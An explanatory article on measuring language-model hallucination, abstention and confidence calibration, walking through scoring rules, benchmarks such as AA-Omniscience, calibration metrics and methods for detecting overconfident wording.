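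The 91% alone doesn't show whether these models were right to decline so often. They may have been, if they had little chance of answering correctly. To check this, Moon made the models answer every question and asked them separately whether each answer was correct. A program converted their responses into probabilities, using questions with known answers, and let an answer through only if its probability exceeded the threshold. With the threshold at 0.5, the program let through answers to 46% of the questions, and 71% of those answers were right. With the extra line, the models themselves answered only 7% of the questions, and 82% of those answers were right. On the scale where a wrong answer loses one point, the program earned about 18 points per 100 questions and the models about 5.

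The program needs suitable questions to learn from, so it is not a general solution. When Moon fitted it on one question set and applied it to another with more obscure subjects, its score at 0.75 was worse than the score for declining every question.

Moon also tested whether the models could apply the rule when told the probability that their answer was correct. The prompt showed a model its own answer and that probability, then asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when these two had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstentions by only about three percentage points.

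These results do not apply directly to the leading models, which did respond to the threshold in the *Nature* experiment. But they show that a high abstention rate can come from the wording of the prompt. Moon therefore recommends that testers also report which questions a model answers, and whether changing the threshold affects when it answers or declines.

### Is the scoring to blame?

The mathematics shows that guessing is the best strategy for maximizing accuracy on a test, but it does not show how much of the guessing in today's models comes from the tests. Kalai and colleagues argue that scores shape development because developers use them to choose data, designs and training methods. This is plausible, and their experiment shows that scoring by accuracy can penalize a useful method. But the experiment did not measure how developers respond when a leaderboard changes.

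Developers can also choose to accept slightly lower accuracy in exchange for far fewer errors, as OpenAI apparently did when it released gpt-5-thinking-mini, which scored lower on SimpleQA than o4-mini. Three of the paper's four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, so they have some interest in an explanation that places part of the responsibility on the people who write tests. That is no reason to reject their argument, which anyone can check, but developers could penalise wrong answers in training without waiting for the tests to change.

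Another objection is that people rarely state a threshold when they ask a chatbot something, so a model could follow the rule in a test and still guess in ordinary conversation. Kalai and colleagues accept this, and say that tests without a stated rule are closer to real use. Such tests could also check whether a model can judge for itself how much an error would matter. For example, a wrong load limit for a lift is more dangerous than a wrong expansion of an acronym. But testers would then have to agree on how harmful each error is.

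The three categories of right, wrong and abstained are also too crude for hedged answers. If someone asks the chatbot when the Carrow Sands barrier opened, "probably in the late 1980s" is a useful and suitably cautious answer, but it doesn't give the year. A strict grader may mark it wrong or count it as an abstention. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this limit too, and would like tests to credit well-judged hedging.

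### AA-Omniscience and its two measures

One prominent test already penalises wrong answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, describe it in *AA-Omniscience*. The test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in law, health, business, software engineering, science and the humanities. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and each has one short answer. One asks for the heating value of a type of coke to one decimal place. The models have no search or other tools, and the prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident.

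A judge model compares each answer with the answer key and marks it correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For the question about coke, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. The main score, which Artificial Analysis now calls the net score, is

net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

The score runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, so the penalty is 1. Setting t/(1 − t) equal to 1 gives t = 0.5, so a model gains on average by answering whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. The prompt does not mention this threshold. A model that declines when it is 60% sure, because 60% falls short of "confident", is following the instructions but will score lower on average than if it had answered.

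Jackson and colleagues also report a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (partially correct + incorrect + not attempted)

This is not the share of answers that are wrong. The bottom of the fraction leaves out every correct answer, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. Take three imaginary models that each face 100 questions and never give a partially correct answer:

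| | Bold model | Cautious model | Silent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 54 | 43 | 0 |
| Wrong | 40 | 33 | 0 |
| Declined | 6 | 24 | 100 |
| Accuracy | 54% | 43% | 0% |
| Hallucination rate | 40/46 = 87% | 33/57 = 58% | 0/100 = 0% |
| Net score | 14 | 10 | 0 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −66 | −56 | 0 |

Accuracy and the net score both rank the bold model first, the cautious model second and the silent model last. The order reverses with the hallucination rate, and also with a penalty of 3, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.75. The cautious model overtakes the bold one once the threshold passes about 0.61.

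The cautious model's answers are no more reliable than the other model's, despite the gap between their rates of 58% and 87%. Of the answers each model gives, 43% are wrong (33 of 76 for the cautious model and 40 of 94 for the other). The cautious model declines more often, but it is no better at picking out the questions it would get wrong. Someone deciding how far to trust an answer needs to know the share of given answers that are wrong, which neither of the test's two measures provides.

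For a user who can easily look up a missing answer, a wrong answer may be much worse than none, and a penalty of 1 is then too lenient. Kalai and colleagues say that the 50% confidence threshold implied by this penalty is not right for every use, though it is arguably better than the threshold of zero implied by plain accuracy.

### From 4.8 to 67 in a year

When the test appeared in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that declined every question would have come fourth. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39%, but their hallucination rates were 81% and 64%. A low hallucination rate did not guarantee a good net score. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of only 26% but answered just 16% of the questions correctly, so its net score works out at about −6.

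Scores have since risen a great deal. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current page for a version launched in October 2026, lists Claude Fable 5.2 first with a net score of 67. Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rates, at about 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%.

The two years' scores are not directly comparable, because version 1.1 removed questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on the new version as a result, so the rise from 4.8 to 67 probably understates the improvement. Memorisation is also unlikely to explain the rise. Artificial Analysis publishes only some of the questions, and across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average.

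Most of the improvement at the top appears to come from knowing more. The published accuracy and net scores allow a rough breakdown per 100 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partially correct | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus, November 2025 | 36 | 31 | 33 | about 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, version 1.1 | 79 | 12 | 9 | about 57% |

Claude Fable 5.2 gives far fewer wrong answers, which matters most to its users. But when it doesn't give the right answer, it gives a wrong one at least as often as the leader of a year earlier. The questions it fails on may be harder, so its judgement may still have improved. Gemini 4's rate shows that a model can decline or give a partial answer nearly every time it doesn't have the right one.

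The new leader would still score −29 under a strict rule that deducts 9 points for each wrong answer. It would earn 79 points for its 79 right answers and lose 108 for its 12 wrong ones. It might decline more often if the prompt stated that penalty. The test's questions were also selected to be hard for leading models, so none of these figures estimates how often a model is wrong in everyday use.

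### Invented items and obscure ones

A simple way to test whether a model will decline is to ask about something that does not exist, since any specific answer must be wrong. Fan and colleagues did this in a side experiment alongside HALLUHARD, their test of long conversations. They wrote 350 short questions on art, research, geography, history and science. For art and research, they compared invented artworks and papers with obscure real ones, such as works by little-known artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. They worded the questions the same way for both, so that only the kind of item differed.

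The models abstained more often on the invented items and gave wrong answers more often about the obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an invented title leaves no consistent trace in the training data, while an obscure real work often leaves a faint one. A faint trace may make an answer seem possible without providing enough information to get it right. This fits the argument about scoring, because a guess about a real work has some chance of earning a point.

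If this pattern holds more widely, a test that uses only invented items will make models look more careful than they are. A chatbot might correctly say that it doesn't know a made-up report on the Carrow Sands barrier, then guess at the findings of Tebbutt's real one. A model that declines to describe an invented paper when the tester supplies the title, as in this experiment, may also still invent titles when it produces references itself.

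Obscure real items are also harder to score than invented ones. A model should always decline a question about an invented painting, but if the painting is real, a correct answer is better than declining. The tester must therefore count how many of the declined questions the model could have answered.

Reasoning before answering affected the models differently. GPT-5.2 abstained considerably more often in its thinking mode, especially on obscure items, while the DeepSeek models tended to abstain less often in theirs. The models abstained much more on these short questions than in HALLUHARD's long answers, so a model that declines a direct question about a painting may still include a guess about it in an essay on the artist.

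## Is a stated confidence of 90% right nine times in ten?

A model can give the probability that its answer is right. Suppose the chatbot gives the length of the Carrow Sands barrier with 90% confidence. A tester can't tell from this one answer whether 90% was the right confidence, because the answer is either right or wrong. The tester needs many answers given with 90% confidence. If the model is well calibrated, about nine in ten of them will be right.

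Developers seldom publish calibration results. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) checked the public reports on nine models or model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found none in any of them. Most of the evidence therefore comes from outside researchers.

### Two ways to get a number

The simplest way is to ask the model for a probability along with its answer, which works with any chatbot. The other way is to read the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens of its answer, if the developer makes them available. For a multiple-choice answer this is the probability of one letter. For an answer of n tokens, testers often take the geometric mean, so that long answers don't score low merely because they are long:

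token confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

(Hedged wording and agreement between repeated answers also carry information about confidence, but they need methods of their own.)

A model's token probabilities and its stated confidence can differ widely for the same answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) compares them for 554 decisions by OpenAI's GPT-4.1, of which 53% were right. Confidence averaged 97% when measured from token probabilities and 55% when the model was asked to state it. Both measures were about equally mediocre at separating right decisions from wrong ones. When the researchers flattened the token probabilities with a temperature of 16.5, the average fell to 53%, matching the share of decisions that were right.

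### Four measures of the same answers

Suppose a chatbot answers 20 questions. It gives ten answers with 90% confidence, and seven are right. It gives the other ten with 60% confidence, and five are right.

To draw a reliability diagram, the tester groups the answers by confidence and plots each group's accuracy against its average confidence. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. This chatbot's two points, (0.9, 0.7) and (0.6, 0.5), lie below it, so the chatbot is overconfident.

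Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |accuracy of group − average confidence of group|

For the chatbot, this is 10/20 × 0.2 + 10/20 × 0.1 = 0.15.

The Brier score needs no groups. If pᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then for N answers

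Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 90% confidence, a right answer adds 0.01 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.81. At 60%, they add 0.16 and 0.36. For a model that gets 7 of 10 answers right at 90% and 5 of 10 right at 60%, the score is (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81 + 5 × 0.16 + 5 × 0.36) / 20 = 0.255. Lower is better, so this is slightly worse than the 0.25 for a model that always gives 50% confidence.

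AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The chatbot's 12 right and 8 wrong answers form 96 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 35 of them and ties in 46, so the AUROC is (35 + 23) / 96 = 0.60.

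A second chatbot might state 60% confidence in every answer and also be right 12 times in 20. The last column of the table shows the first chatbot's results after a tester has relabelled its 90% as 70% and its 60% as 50% to match its accuracy.

| | 90% or 60% | Always 60% | Relabelled as 70% or 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.255 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

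The chatbot that always gives 60% as its confidence has a perfect ECE and a better Brier score than the first chatbot, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. Replacing 60% with another number wouldn't help, because every answer would still have the same confidence. The first chatbot's numbers are wrong, but a tester can correct them using a sample of checked answers.

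AUROC can mislead too. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated a confidence score that reflected only how hard each question was and ignored the answer. It reached an AUROC of 0.83 and an ECE of 0.01, even though it would give "1987" and "1978" the same confidence as answers to the same question.

ECE also depends on how the tester groups the answers. If eight of the ten answers at 60% had been right instead of five, the ECE with two groups would be 0.20. With all 20 answers in one group, the average confidence and the accuracy would both be 75%, so the ECE would be 0. Small groups, by contrast, can make a well-calibrated model look miscalibrated. A perfectly calibrated model that gives ten answers at 90% will often get more or fewer than nine right by chance, and the gap between its accuracy and 90% will average 7 percentage points.

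### Hard tests and easy tests

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. The researchers preregistered the study, committing to an analysis plan beforehand, and they list where they departed from it.

The average hides a large difference between tests. On logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, GPT-4o stated 86% confidence and got 36% right. On school-level science questions, it stated 92% and got 97% right. Psychologists have long seen this pattern in people, who tend to be too confident on hard questions and not confident enough on easy ones. They call it the hard-easy effect. It arises if confidence follows difficulty only loosely, because accuracy then falls faster than confidence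 as questions get harder. A model's average overconfidence therefore depends on how many hard questions the test includes.

Difficulty is awkward to measure, since what is hard for people may be easy for a model. Michael and colleagues therefore built LifeEval, in which difficulty follows from arithmetic. A typical question states that an American man has lived to at least 25, asks at what age he will die, and asks how likely the guess is to fall within 5 years of the truth. The margin can be 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. If the model guesses age k with a margin of r years, official US life tables give the true probability:

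P = Σ Sᵢ × qᵢ, for every age i from k − r to k + r

Here Sᵢ is the chance that such a person lives to age i, and qᵢ is the chance that someone who reaches age i dies at that age. The tester can compare the stated confidence directly with this probability, without waiting for the outcome and without the noise of scoring answers as right or wrong.

With a margin of 1 year, the models stated an average confidence of 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5%, below the true probability of 92.0%. Claude Haiku 3 barely adjusted its confidence for difficulty. Its confidence averaged about 80%, and its overconfidence grew by almost one percentage point for each point that the best achievable probability fell.

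The five models sold as reasoning models were much better calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.037 against 0.150 for the other six. Some may have memorized the answers, because the life tables are public, but memorization can't explain the whole advantage. A judge model found strong signs of specific table values in 71% of the responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro and from DeepSeek-R1. It found almost none in the responses from Claude Sonnet 3.7, another reasoning model, which still had an ECE of only 0.040. The hard-easy effect also remained when the researchers kept only the responses with no sign of the tables.

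### One's own answer and somebody else's

A model's confidence in an answer also depends on who appears to have given it. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed models a multiple-choice question with a proposed answer and measured their confidence in that answer. They compared confidence when the answer was in the assistant's part of the conversation, as though the model had written it, with confidence when the same answer was in the user's part.

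The researchers measured confidence in three ways: as the probability of the token "true" when the model judges the answer, as a percentage, and on a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high", which they converted to numbers. The table shows how many percentage points higher the confidence was when the answer appeared to be the model's own.

| Measure of confidence | Average of six open models | GPT-5.2 |
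|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 15.8 | 7.6 |
| Percentage | 18.1 | 11.2 |
| Scale in words | 26.8 | 22.2 |

The paper's figure of "up to 26%" is the average across models for the scale in words. Individual models ranged from 2.5 points for the larger Llama 3.1 to 46 points for the larger Qwen3. The models' lower confidence in the user's answers is surprising, because chatbots are known for agreeing with their users.

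The researchers presented each of the four options in turn as the model's own answer, so three quarters of these answers were wrong and most were not ones the model would have chosen. The question also referred to "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other. On three further tests, including mathematics problems and questions without options, the average effect was smaller, at 8 to 20 points.

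Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking the model how confident it is, and they report a lower expected calibration error (ECE) when they do this. On the four-option test, though, almost anything that lowers confidence will lower the ECE, because most of the proposed answers are wrong. A model's confidence in the four options should add up to 100%, but the total was between 198% and 315% when the answers were presented as the model's own, and still between 135% and 243% when they were presented as the user's.

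### How the procedure changes the result

Researchers disagree about whether stated or token confidence is better calibrated. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, May 2026) offers a reason. The study covered 20 combinations of five open models and four question sets. Kim and Kang kept each answer, its stated confidence and its right-or-wrong label fixed. When they read the answer's token probabilities, they changed only the text before it, using either the bare question or the prompt that had originally produced the answer.

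Average token confidence rose from 15% after the bare question to 73% after the original prompt. The difference in ECE between the two methods shifted by 0.287 on average, almost as much as the difference itself after the bare question (0.304). In 8 of the 20 combinations, the change of prompt reversed which method was better. Token confidence also ranked the answers better after the original prompt, with its AUROC rising from 0.57 to 0.76, compared with 0.70 for stated confidence.

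Most of the change came from the instructions in the prompt, probably because a model tends to answer a bare question with a full sentence. A short answer such as "1987" then gets a low probability, even if the model would have put 1987 in the sentence. When the prompt asks for only a short answer, full sentences no longer take up much of the probability.

Michael and colleagues found that reasoning before the answer also distorts token confidence. Once a model has written "therefore the answer should be C", the letter C is almost certain to come next, however weak the reasoning was.

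Stated confidence avoids these problems but depends on how the tester asks for it. In January 2026, Xia and colleagues tried seven equivalent requests, which varied the scale (0 to 1, 0 to 100% or 0 to 10), the key word ("probability", "certainty" or "confidence") and whether the model should reply in numbers or words. GPT-4o's stated confidence in one unchanged answer ranged from 0.05 to 0.95. They chose that example to illustrate the problem, but they also compared five methods across nine models and found that stated confidence was the most sensitive to rewording.

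Stated confidence also depends on the form of the answer. Kim and Kang gave models correct answers to trivia questions in two accepted forms, such as a usual name and an alias. The models stated 11 points more confidence in the standard form than in the other.

Models also state few distinct confidence values. In Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Qwen3-32B used only eight different values on one dataset, and more than half of its answers had a stated confidence of exactly 95%. Some tests discard the least confident answers first and track the accuracy of the rest. They have no way to order tied answers, so the tester must decide how to draw the accuracy curve across the tie. One method, which bases confidence on agreement between repeated answers, ranked first or last depending on whether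 the curve was drawn as a straight line or a step.

Errors in the data can also look like poor calibration. Ghosh and Panday (2026), in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, report an ECE of 0.726 for Kimi K2 and conclude that weak models are the most overconfident. But Kimi K2 scored 6.6% on a test with four options per question, where blind guessing would give about 25%, so it seems likely that the grading program misread its answers. Some of the confidence values recorded for Claude Haiku 4.5 must also lie outside the 0 to 100 scale, because they have a mean of 86 and a standard deviation of 41, and a mean of 86 on that scale allows a standard deviation of at most about 35.

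### Results for the models of 2026

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models in July on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Some had answers that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. A model that guesses at random and always states 25% would have a Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the models did worse, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was last with 0.367. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for the best score, 0.103, close to the 0.105 of the one person who took the test. Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question.

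The researchers conclude that the most accurate model is not the best calibrated. Their own figures don't support this well, because the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, tied for first place. The Brier score also can't separate accuracy from calibration, because it rewards both.

Later models range from underconfident to very overconfident. *EarthRecord* (2026), a November test on land changes seen in satellite images, includes questions that a model can answer by computing from recorded data and questions that need a map. The table compares average stated confidence with accuracy, counting only runs in which the model answered.

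| Model | Computed: stated | Computed: right | Map: stated | Map: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71% | 94% | 63% | 79% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88% | 95% | 82% | 87% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 88% | 94% | 77% | 80% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 78% | 79% | 55% | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94% | 92% | 91% | 66% |

Claude Opus 5.5 was right far more often than its stated confidence implied. Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence was above 90% on both types of question, but it got a third of the map questions wrong.

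GPT-6 Sol was slightly underconfident here, but it was overconfident by 16 points in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), where it judged whether texts contained hallucinations. That paper also tested several decision models, which choose between fixed options and return a probability. The dataset explained 58% of the variation in their overconfidence, while the choice of model explained only 15%. A model's calibration score on one task is therefore a weak guide to its calibration on another.

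Other results from the autumn mostly show overconfidence. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers with at least 90% confidence. In the simpler version of the task, these answers averaged 98.5% confidence, but 82.9% were right. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on difficult questions with images, and all eight were overconfident. The gap between confidence and accuracy was 10 points for the best model, Claude Sonnet 5, and nearly 60 for the worst.

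Choi and colleagues also show how a tester can use poor confidence scores. The tester groups the answers by confidence, checks a random sample from each group, and weights the results by group size. This gives a sound estimate of accuracy even if the stated confidences are wrong. With 200 checked answers from GPT-5.5, the estimate was typically off by 2.5 points. A plain random sample of the same size would typically be off by about 2.8 points, so grouping by confidence saved little work in this case.

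The most extreme overconfidence appeared in research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, with a probability for each. They removed 13 that were already solved or badly stated. The model then worked on the remaining 87 for about three weeks and settled nine.

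| Stated probability | Conjectures | Settled |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0 |

The average forecast of 61.7% implied that about 54 of the open conjectures would be settled, but only nine were. The Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.351, compared with 0.25 for forecasting 50% every time and 0.09 for forecasting 10%. The forecasts still helped to rank the conjectures by how likely they were to be settled, with an AUROC of 0.71. With only nine successes, though, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.5, which is no better than chance, to 0.9.

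The way the model chose the problems made overconfidence more likely. It picked problems for which its estimate was high, so estimates that were too high were more likely to make the list than estimates that were too low. The study can't show how the model would have rated conjectures that someone else picked.

Stated confidence may also be no higher for right answers than for wrong ones. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models had to identify a text by its author's age. Confidence had a clear positive correlation with correctness only for Claude Fable 5, and that correlation was weak, at 0.12. Average confidence was 88% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 62% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so stated confidence was a better guide to which model had answered than to whether the answer was right.

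### Does post-training cause the overconfidence?

Post-training turns a text predictor into an assistant, often using people's ratings of its answers. Many researchers blame it for overconfidence, and there is good evidence that it can make calibration worse. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six open models before and after post-training, using token confidence on multiple-choice questions. The average ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.19, and to 0.22 when they also used the chat format, even though accuracy improved.

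The comparison can't show which part of post-training is responsible. One possible cause is the human ratings, since people may prefer answers that sound sure. Another is scoring that gives no credit for "I don't know", as Kalai and colleagues argue. A released model has been through every stage of post-training, and the developers of the leading closed models don't offer the earlier versions for testing.

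It is also unclear how far the result applies to the confidence users see. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for a percentage instead of reading token probabilities, the models were poorly calibrated even before post-training, with an average ECE of 0.39, which rose to 0.61 afterwards. Kim and Kang also found that the text before the answer affects token confidence less in models without post-training, so some of the measured difference could depend on the prompt.

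Further training does not always lead to overconfidence either. *GLiDE* (2026) describes a small decision model that learned from larger reasoning models and has an ECE of 0.02, which its developers attribute to training rather than to a later correction. Reasoning models did best on LifeEval, and Claude Opus 5.5 was underconfident on satellite images. To find the cause, a developer would have to train copies of one model with different rewards and measure both stated and token confidence after each stage.

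## How is overconfident wording detected?

Few people ask a chatbot to state its confidence as a percentage, so a tester usually has only the wording of an answer to judge from and must score how sure that wording sounds.

### Counting hedges and boosters

In the simplest method, a program counts words from two lists. Hedges, such as "may" and "perhaps", weaken a statement, and boosters, such as "clearly", strengthen it. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses 12 hedges, among them "seem", "might", "probably" and "unclear", and seven boosters, among them "obviously" and "definitely". Its program matches whole words, so "maybe" doesn't also count as "may". It also ignores a match if a word such as "not" or "never" appears in the three tokens before it, so "not clearly" doesn't count as a booster.

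The method is easy to run and repeat, but it makes obvious mistakes. In "the old gates could hold back a two-metre surge", the word "could" describes an ability, yet the program counts it as a hedge. It misses the hedge in "I'd guess 1987" because the phrase contains no listed word. The rule about negation removes "not likely" from the count altogether. The most serious problem is with flat assertions such as "The barrier is 240 metres long", which scores as neutral because it has no hedges or boosters, although most readers would take it as certain.

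A longer list helps only so much. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, had GPT-5 mini word correct answers at four levels of confidence, then compared the English versions with a published list of hedges. Only 67.5% contained a term from the list. (The other third isn't all undetected doubt, since some of the answers were meant to sound sure.)

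Counts are also hard to compare across languages. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), 80% of GPT-4o's expressions of confidence in Mandarin were strong, compared with 42% in English. In Japanese, 59% were weak. These differences broadly follow how speakers of each language usually express confidence, so they don't show that GPT-4o is more certain of its answers in Mandarin.

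### Asking a judge model to rate the tone

A judge model can rate how confident a whole sentence sounds. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) includes a prompt for scoring confidence from 0 to 100 based only on tone, without outside knowledge. Without that restriction, a judge might give "240 metres" a low score because it is the wrong length for the barrier, even if the sentence sounds certain.

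The prompt in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) adds sample phrases, each with the average and spread of the ratings people gave it. It also instructs the judge to score a sentence without any hedging close to 100, which covers the flat assertions that a word list misses.

Refusals are hard to rate consistently. One rating prompt scores an abstention near 0, but scores a firm statement that there is too little information near 100. Another prompt, in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, gives the highest score to any answer that avoids the question. Unless testers score refusals separately, the answers of a model that often says "I don't know" could therefore be rated as hesitant in one study and confident in another.

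### DeepTRACE's rule for debate questions

Some statements, such as "the barrier opened in 1987", should sound certain, so a high confidence rating does not by itself show overconfidence. A tester must compare the tone with something else. DeepTRACE, an audit of search and research systems by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, compares it with how balanced the answer is. It applies this test only to its 168 leading questions on disputed subjects.

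A judge model labels each statement in an answer as supporting, opposing or neutral towards the view that the question implies. The answer is one-sided if it has no supporting statements or no opposing ones. The judge also rates the confidence of the whole answer from 1 to 5. An answer counts as overconfident if it is one-sided and has a confidence rating of 5.

The last column of this table follows from the other two:

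| System | One-sided | Overconfident | One-sided answers rated 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, search | 83.4% | 81.6% | 98% |
| GPT-4.5, search | 90.4% | 70.7% | 78% |
| Bing, search | 48.7% | 29.5% | 61% |
| GPT-5, deep research | 54.7% | 15.2% | 28% |
| Gemini, deep research | 80.1% | 11.2% | 14% |
| Perplexity, deep research | 63.1% | 5.6% | 9% |
| Copilot, Think Deeper | 94.8% | 0.0% | 0% |

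Perplexity's overconfidence rate was 81.6% in search mode and 5.6% in research mode. Most of that difference comes from tone. The share of one-sided answers was only 20 percentage points lower in research mode, but far fewer of those answers received the top rating for confidence.

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues take the low rates as a sign that research agents are relatively good at hedging. This is uncertain because only answers with the top confidence rating of 5 could count as overconfident. Copilot's answers were almost all one-sided and none counted as overconfident, but all of them could have been rated 4, which still means "confident". Longer answers may also be less likely to get a 5, because a few hedges could lower the rating even if the main claim is just as firm. Perplexity's research answers averaged 30 statements, compared with 19 in search mode.

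The rule is convenient because a judge can apply it without knowing the true answer. For example, a judge can check whether an answer gives both sides of whether alternative energy can replace fossil fuels, even though nobody has an answer key for that question. But without a true answer to compare against, the judge can't detect a factual error stated with confidence. Suppose someone asks why flood barriers are a waste of money. An answer that argues both sides but falsely claims that the Carrow Sands barrier halved flood damage will pass. When the evidence points one way, a firm, one-sided answer may be right and still count as overconfident. The rule also doesn't apply to ordinary factual questions, which have no sides to balance.

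### Comparing the tone with repeated answers

For factual questions, a tester can compare how sure a claim sounds with how often the model repeats it when asked the same question many times. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, call the match between the two faithfulness. If a model is equally likely to answer "1987" and "1978", answering "1987" without qualification hides that uncertainty from the reader.

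The test has four steps:

1. A judge model extracts the claims from an answer and gives each a decisiveness score from 0 to 1. This is the probability that a reader would give the claim, going only by the wording.
2. The tested model answers the same question 20 more times.
3. The judge checks which of the new answers contradict each claim. The model's confidence in a claim is 1 minus the share that contradict it.
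4. A program compares the two scores for each of the n claims:

faithfulness = 1 − (1/n) × Σ |decisivenessᵢ − confidenceᵢ|

Suppose a chatbot without a search tool writes, "The Carrow Sands barrier opened in 1987 and is probably 240 metres long." The judge gives the date a decisiveness of 1 and the length 0.7. Of the 20 new answers, eight give a different year, so confidence in the date is 0.6 and the gap is 0.4. Six give a different length, so confidence in the length is 0.7 and there is no gap. Faithfulness is 1 − (0.4 + 0)/2 = 0.8. Hedging a date that the model gives every time would also lower the score. The score doesn't depend on whether the claims are true, so the barrier's actual length of 204 metres doesn't affect it.

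A model that always sounds certain has a faithfulness score equal to its average confidence, so it can score well just because the questions are easy. To correct for this, Yona and colleagues sort the answers into ten groups by confidence, average the faithfulness within each group, and then average the groups. They call the result conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). On this measure, a model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5, which they use as the baseline. Without special instructions, the five models they tested scored between 0.52 and 0.57. With instructions to express uncertainty, the highest score was 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on one of the two question sets.

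The baseline of 0.5 makes the models look better than they are. If a model sounded 50% sure of everything, its average distance from confidence levels spread evenly between 0 and 1 would be 0.25, so its cMFG would be 0.75. That is better than Gemini Ultra's score, even though readers could learn nothing about the model's confidence from its wording. Yona and colleagues say that a random level of decisiveness also scores 0.5, but levels drawn evenly between 0 and 1 would average 0.67. A cMFG score should therefore be reported with the correlation between decisiveness and confidence. Yona and colleagues found that this correlation was weak even in two of their best cases.

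### Do newer models hedge more faithfully?

*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with 16 models and ten sets of questions, using a judge prompt that agreed better with human ratings. Without instructions about uncertainty, the models' average cMFG scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. With the best simple prompt for each set of questions, they ranged from 0.50 to 0.62, still below what a model could get by hedging everything equally. Across question sets and prompts, the correlation between average decisiveness and average confidence was between −0.22 and 0.23 for 14 of the 16 models. Liu and colleagues then wrote prompts that tell a model to reflect on its own confidence before answering. These raised cMFG by up to 61%, and human raters preferred the resulting answers to those from a simple prompt in 83% of comparisons.

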